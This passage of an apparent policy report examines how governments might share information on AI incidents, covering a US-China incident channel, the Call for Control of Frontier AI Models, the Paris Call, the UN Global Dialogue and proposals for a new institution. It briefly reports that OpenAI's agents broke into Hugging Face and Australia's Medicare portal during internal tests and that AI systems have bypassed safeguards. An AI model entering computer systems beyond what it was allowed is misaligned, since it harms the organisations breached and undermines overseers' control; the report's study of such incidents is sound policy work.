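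If governments had asked similar questions about AI incidents, the Medicare breach would have qualified for international notice despite the minor harm, because it was unexpected and the same agents could reach computers in other countries, and did. A rule based only on injury or damage would have missed it. But the answer to "could it happen abroad?" is yes for nearly every incident involving a model on the internet, so governments would need a stricter version of that question to avoid the flood of reports that the Frontier Model Forum fears.

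Mengesha gives further reasons to be cautious about the comparison. AI incidents do not fall into clear categories as nuclear accidents do, and the older systems built up trust over decades. A government also usually needs the developer's logs to learn what an agent did, whereas a health ministry can test patients itself.

He proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies record in advance how they would respond to particular events. A public authority would write the scenarios and check the plans for gaps and contradictions. If one scenario had been "a foreign developer finds that its agent has entered a government website", OpenAI might have planned to write to the public mailbox, while Services Australia might have expected the developer to call a minister. An official comparing the two plans could have fixed the problem quickly.

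Companies may resist publishing a plan because it limits their freedom in a crisis and costs money to keep up to date. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for example with access to public computing, and taking a bond that companies would lose if they failed to act as promised. Governments might be even less willing to show foreign companies how they would respond to an intrusion. They could still exchange the least revealing parts, such as whom to call and how soon that person must reply.

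A common reporting form would be a smaller step. The OECD published a framework for AI incident reports in 2025, with 29 items that countries can adapt to their own laws. If national authorities accepted the same core items, a developer could write one notice and send it to all of them. The leaders of Norway and Finland also asked for shared reporting in their call for control of frontier models, which Australia joined on 21 September.

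### The channel between the United States and China

After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, from Axios, dates the announcement to 25 September. The United States said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China said it valued the US use of the term, but in its own statement the next day it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November.

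Neither government appears to have announced using the incident channel. Either might prefer to keep a message secret, so this does not prove that the channel has gone unused.

The American and Chinese governments need a channel for reporting incidents more than friendly governments do. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese ministry's website during a test, Chinese officials would probably suspect American intelligence. Promptly telling them that it was an accident, when it happened and which company was responsible might keep them from retaliating. They would still have to decide whether to believe this, but they could check the times and the affected files against their own logs.

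The sender would also have reasons to stay silent. By sending a notice, it would reveal what an unreleased model can do and admit that someone in its country had accessed the recipient's computers. The recipient might learn of a weakness in its own systems from a rival that has known about it for days. Officials could make notices easier to send by agreeing that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility and that the recipient will not publish it for a fixed period.

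The US government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 29 days before it told the victim. If the website had been Chinese and the company had told nobody in Washington, the US government would have had nothing to send through the channel. China has the same problem with its own developers. Each government therefore needs a rule requiring its developers to report incidents that affect the other country to the office that runs the channel.

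Earlier lines of communication between the United States and China have failed because one side did not want to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary. Officials who are not ministers could keep an AI channel working through such a quarrel, particularly if they already knew one another. Monthly test messages would show each side whether the other was answering.

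## Negotiating information sharing between governments

After the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI, a minister reportedly lobbied to restore access. Institutes can agree among themselves on how to count a successful attack, but they need ministers and diplomats when another government has refused permission.

Diplomats can also bring in more countries. The International Network has ten members, while the UN has 193. Most UN members have no frontier developer and cannot offer early test results. But AI agents can break into computers on their territory, and the victims may notice first, as Hugging Face did. Even a state with no AI companies can promise to pass on what victims find, preserve the logs and keep a partner's information confidential.

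### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call in New York on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed by text message within ten minutes to support it, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of the Journal's story.

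The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation".
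- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Even the "mandatory" testing is only a request to companies. The signatories could make it compulsory in their own countries, but they do not promise to. If everyone complied, evaluators would learn more from developers, governments would learn more from each other about incidents, and countries without testers would get help from those that have them.

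The word "deployment" may also leave a gap. If it means public release, a developer could honour the first request in full while its staff used a dangerous model for months before any outsider saw it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal during internal tests. A later text could instead include a request for independent testing before a model first gets internet access.

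Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the Call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Both Finland's president and its prime minister signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call brought in eight countries, including Norway, South Africa and Türkiye, that have no seat in the International Network, either directly or through the EU.

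The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign at the launch. Only half of the International Network's members signed then. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that nine more countries signed soon afterwards, though the United States and China still had not.

Britain's absence is the most surprising, given how much its institute does. It had also refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, partly because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The same objection would apply to the Call. Britain also had reason to avoid irritating the White House that month, but it is unclear whether either reason was decisive.

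### The meeting of 28 October

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting five weeks after the launch, and leaders from 31 countries took part. Some governments sent ministers, such as Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu.

Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* summarises the joint statement that followed. Støre said there was a consensus that governments could not ignore warnings about the risks. Experts from interested countries would now study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. The statement came from the two hosts, so it does not commit the other participants.

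Thematic groups will do part of the work. Romania offered to use them to share its experience of dealing with security threats, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Neither Romanian report lists the groups' subjects or gives a deadline. A government that joins should ask early whether its group will exchange incident reports or only write about how governments might exchange them.

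Singapore made the most concrete proposal. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot to develop and test secure ways of sharing incident reports. The pilot would cover near misses as well as serious failures, and draw on both companies and governments. He compared this to aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes.

Under the aviation rules, the country where an accident happens notifies the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and they may send experts to join the investigation. Each side then sees evidence that the other holds. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have told the United States about the Medicare breach and could have expected help with OpenAI's logs in return. But Australia did not know about the breach until OpenAI reported it, so an AI version would also need the developer's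 country to notify the victim's. The United States and China are both members of the aviation system, but they may not both join the pilot.

### The Paris Call

France, which had stayed out of the Call for Control at its launch, arranged its own meeting on 9 November. President Macron brought together the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, some of them by video. The US Treasury secretary and the heads of several AI companies also took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

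The meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, signed it. Britain and Japan attended but did not sign. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign either.

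ABC Color's account of the French communiqué describes much more specific exchanges than the Call for Control does. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. They promised better early warnings and incident notices, including for loss of control, and will consider creating a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to help qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report serious risks.

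Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the communiqué contains no timetable and no sanctions. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement. Still, outsiders will easily be able to check what is in the repository. It will be harder to settle who decides which results are "non-sensitive". If developers decide alone, they may publish the flattering results and call the rest sensitive. Listing the title and date of every withheld test would make this harder, and would seldom help an attacker.

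### What governments asked for in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of consultations beforehand, which produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

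Capacity-building means giving a country the people, equipment and institutions to do something for itself. The ranking probably reflects how few governments have anyone who can test a frontier model, though the published summary does not separate rich governments from poor ones or show how close the result was. The ranking also does not show that governments care little about safety, since a country that wants to train its own testers might well count that as capacity-building.

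The ranking suggests that many governments want different information from the kind institutes find hardest to share. Britain and the United States argued about unreleased models, but a health ministry with no testers could do little with a confidential score for one. It would get more from evaluation software, training, test questions in its own languages, computing time, and an expert to call when officials do not understand a result. An institute can share nearly all of this without a developer's permission, though it has to spare the staff.

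This gives diplomats something to trade. A country with an institute could train two or three testers from a country without one, and the second country could agree to report AI incidents and help check tests in local languages. The Call for Control leaves room for this bargain because its second request combines incident reports with access to expertise. If its signatories offer only warnings, they may lose support to China, which presents its planned World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to help countries build their own capabilities. In July, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up. Speakers at a discussion of that summer's summits, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, saw no clear commitments in it and thought Chinese help came mostly through open models.

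Nothing agreed in Geneva is binding. The United States sent an adviser from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the EU asked for a credible scientific baseline. The UN Scientific Panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Some people at the summits discussion called Geneva the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global rules on AI, and others found it abstract. Both may be right, since a two-day meeting of 193 states was unlikely to settle what information governments would share and with whom.

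### Smaller and more powerful forums

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, two days after the launch of the Call for Control. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that democratic governments should shape the most important decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation systems to track AI progress around the world and an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Unlike the other forums discussed here, the Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

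Britain's foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that governments must be able to see what AI companies are doing, and that UK AISI was working "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading labs (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

News of the White House's request to developers broke the next day. A partner that had relied on the speech would have misunderstood what Britain could test that week.

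Canada's AI minister gathered like-minded colleagues on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. A joint British and Canadian statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, mentions the meeting but does not list the participants or any decisions.

The G7 leaders discussed incident sharing, supply chains and infrastructure at Evian in June. The "trusted partners" idea raised there concerned access to models. Tanner and colleagues single out one of the leaders' nine declarations, on protecting children online. The leaders did not mention the G7's Hiroshima AI Process in any of their texts, although its framework for companies to report on how they manage risks had been updated in May.

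Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to work towards a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 is small enough to negotiate in detail and includes both the United States and China. Støre hopes that the G7 and the British G20 presidency will take up the Call's subject because he considers them more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Politico interview. But only six of the G20's 21 members signed the Call at its launch, and the group works by consensus, so any member can weaken a text.

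In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November, Norway and Britain agreed to explore exchanges between UK AISI and AI Norway on the capabilities and risks of advanced models. They also agreed to explore how their initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums. Through this work, Britain can support Norway's aims without signing the Call.

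Pax Silica, a group led by the US State Department, works on secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June summit. Its best-defined information project is a platform to track and certify shipments, starting with Panama's ports and customs. The Korea Times' *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* reports that in November ten participants, including Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and promoting growth. None of this would give AI safety institutes test results. But many members want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, according to people at the summits discussion, and the group gives them a regular chance to ask for it.

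| Forum | Information that would move | From whom to whom | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Incident reports; evaluation expertise; access for testers | Between governments; from developers to evaluators | No |
| Paris Call | Non-sensitive test results; early warnings | From developers and governments to the public and each other | No known penalties |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments' needs and policies; scientific findings | Among all UN members | No |
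| Security Council session | Warnings and proposals | From companies and governments to the Council | The speeches do not; a resolution could |
| Canada's ministerial meeting | Not published | Among like-minded ministers | Nothing announced |
| G7 | Incident information; companies' reports on risk | Among members; from companies to the public | No |
| G20 in 2027 | Access for independent experts, if Britain gets its way | From developers to experts | Still to be negotiated |
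| Pax Silica | Shipment and supply-chain data | From ports, customs and companies to partners | Its founding declaration does not |

### The dispute over a new institution

President Trump told the UN on 22 September that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the next day that rapid progress did not justify restricting the technology with new structures of global governance. American officials could also object on practical grounds that an institution able to verify what developers do would need access to their secrets, and some of its members would be competitors.

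The signatories argue that AI systems have already bypassed safeguards and entered real computer systems, and that AI could develop faster than governments can manage its risks. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, drew a parallel with her country's work against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *Australia eyes AI as major foreign policy challenge*. Stubb would personally prefer a body within the UN, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he is keeping other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN connection. Carney has suggested a global body for "technology stability".

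The International Atomic Energy Agency is an encouraging example of how quickly governments can act. It opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. But it had the backing of the leading nuclear power, and the Soviet Union joined too. Uranium is also easier to track than model weights, because inspectors can weigh it and compare the result with a country's records, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another.

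Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) recommends expanding the existing set of organisations instead of consolidating them, because networks can respond faster. Existing organisations already do much of the proposed institution's work. The International Network develops testing methods, and the UN panel assesses the science. But no existing body calls governments together when a model crosses a threshold.

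Governments would first have to agree on the threshold. This is difficult because diplomats could agree on the words "able to carry out a network attack" and wrongly believe they had settled it. The hypothetical model that succeeded in 20 of 100 attacks is well below a threshold of success in more than half of attempts. But if the threshold is at least one success in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would meet it in about 89 per cent of such tests (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

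Convening governments might need only a small secretariat, an agreed test and a list of people who can be reached at any hour. The United States would have less reason to object to this than to an inspectorate, though it might still refuse. Someone would also have to tell the secretariat that a model had crossed the test's threshold, and the developer would usually know first.

### Enforcing the laws that exist

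AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, disagrees with the Call's starting point. According to cash.ch, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years and that the companies could carry on in the meantime. He said the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and the laws against hacking, and by holding developers liable. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

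He has a good point about time. The European Commission's president signed the Call seven weeks after her AI Office gained the power to fine developers, and nothing in the Call prevents the Office from using that power while diplomats negotiate.

Enforcement is less useful for getting information to other countries. The AI Office has no duty to share what it learns with foreign regulators, and Kenya or Singapore cannot fine a company under European law. Prison sentences, such as those under the criminal offence suggested in Australia's review, could also discourage early reporting. Governments need fines to make developers careful, but they also need information-sharing agreements that set out who is told when developers are not careful enough.

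Finland is trying both levels at once. Before an EU summit on AI in November, Finland and Estonia asked for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție* also describes a Hungarian proposal for national contact points in case a developer loses control of a model, and for a team of evaluators who already have security clearances. The contact points don't require a global agreement, and countries outside the EU could add their own later.

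### A group without the United States and China

Many analysts doubt that a global standards body could achieve much without American and Chinese support, according to Reporter.gr. The countries pressing hardest for such a body mostly use frontier models built elsewhere. According to the UN panel's figures, cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent.

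Such a group cannot count on early access to American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised in the Paris Call to help independent evaluators, and both companies' leaders asked the Security Council for international cooperation. But the US export order in June showed that a company can keep its promises to the group only as far as its own government allows. The group seems to have even less basis for expecting access to unreleased Chinese models.

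It can still learn a good deal without either government's permission by testing released and open models and requiring information from companies that sell in its members' markets. Canada and France also have their own AI companies, Cohere and Mistral, which signed the Paris Call.

The group could probably gain most from sharing incident reports. The countries in Singapore's pilot could collect the notices that organisations in their territory have received from OpenAI and other developers. By comparing dates, methods and affected software, they could find out whether the same fault had let agents into a hospital in Denmark and a ministry in Kenya. They could then warn the members that had not yet received a notice.

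This arrangement would work much better with the United States, which could ask the developer for logs. The US government has been willing to take part in some international talks. It belongs to the International Network, sent its Treasury secretary to the Paris meeting, and agreed to an incident channel with China. It could join a pilot on incident reports without accepting a new institution. Norway, Finland and Singapore should therefore invite it to the pilot separately and let it join as an observer first.
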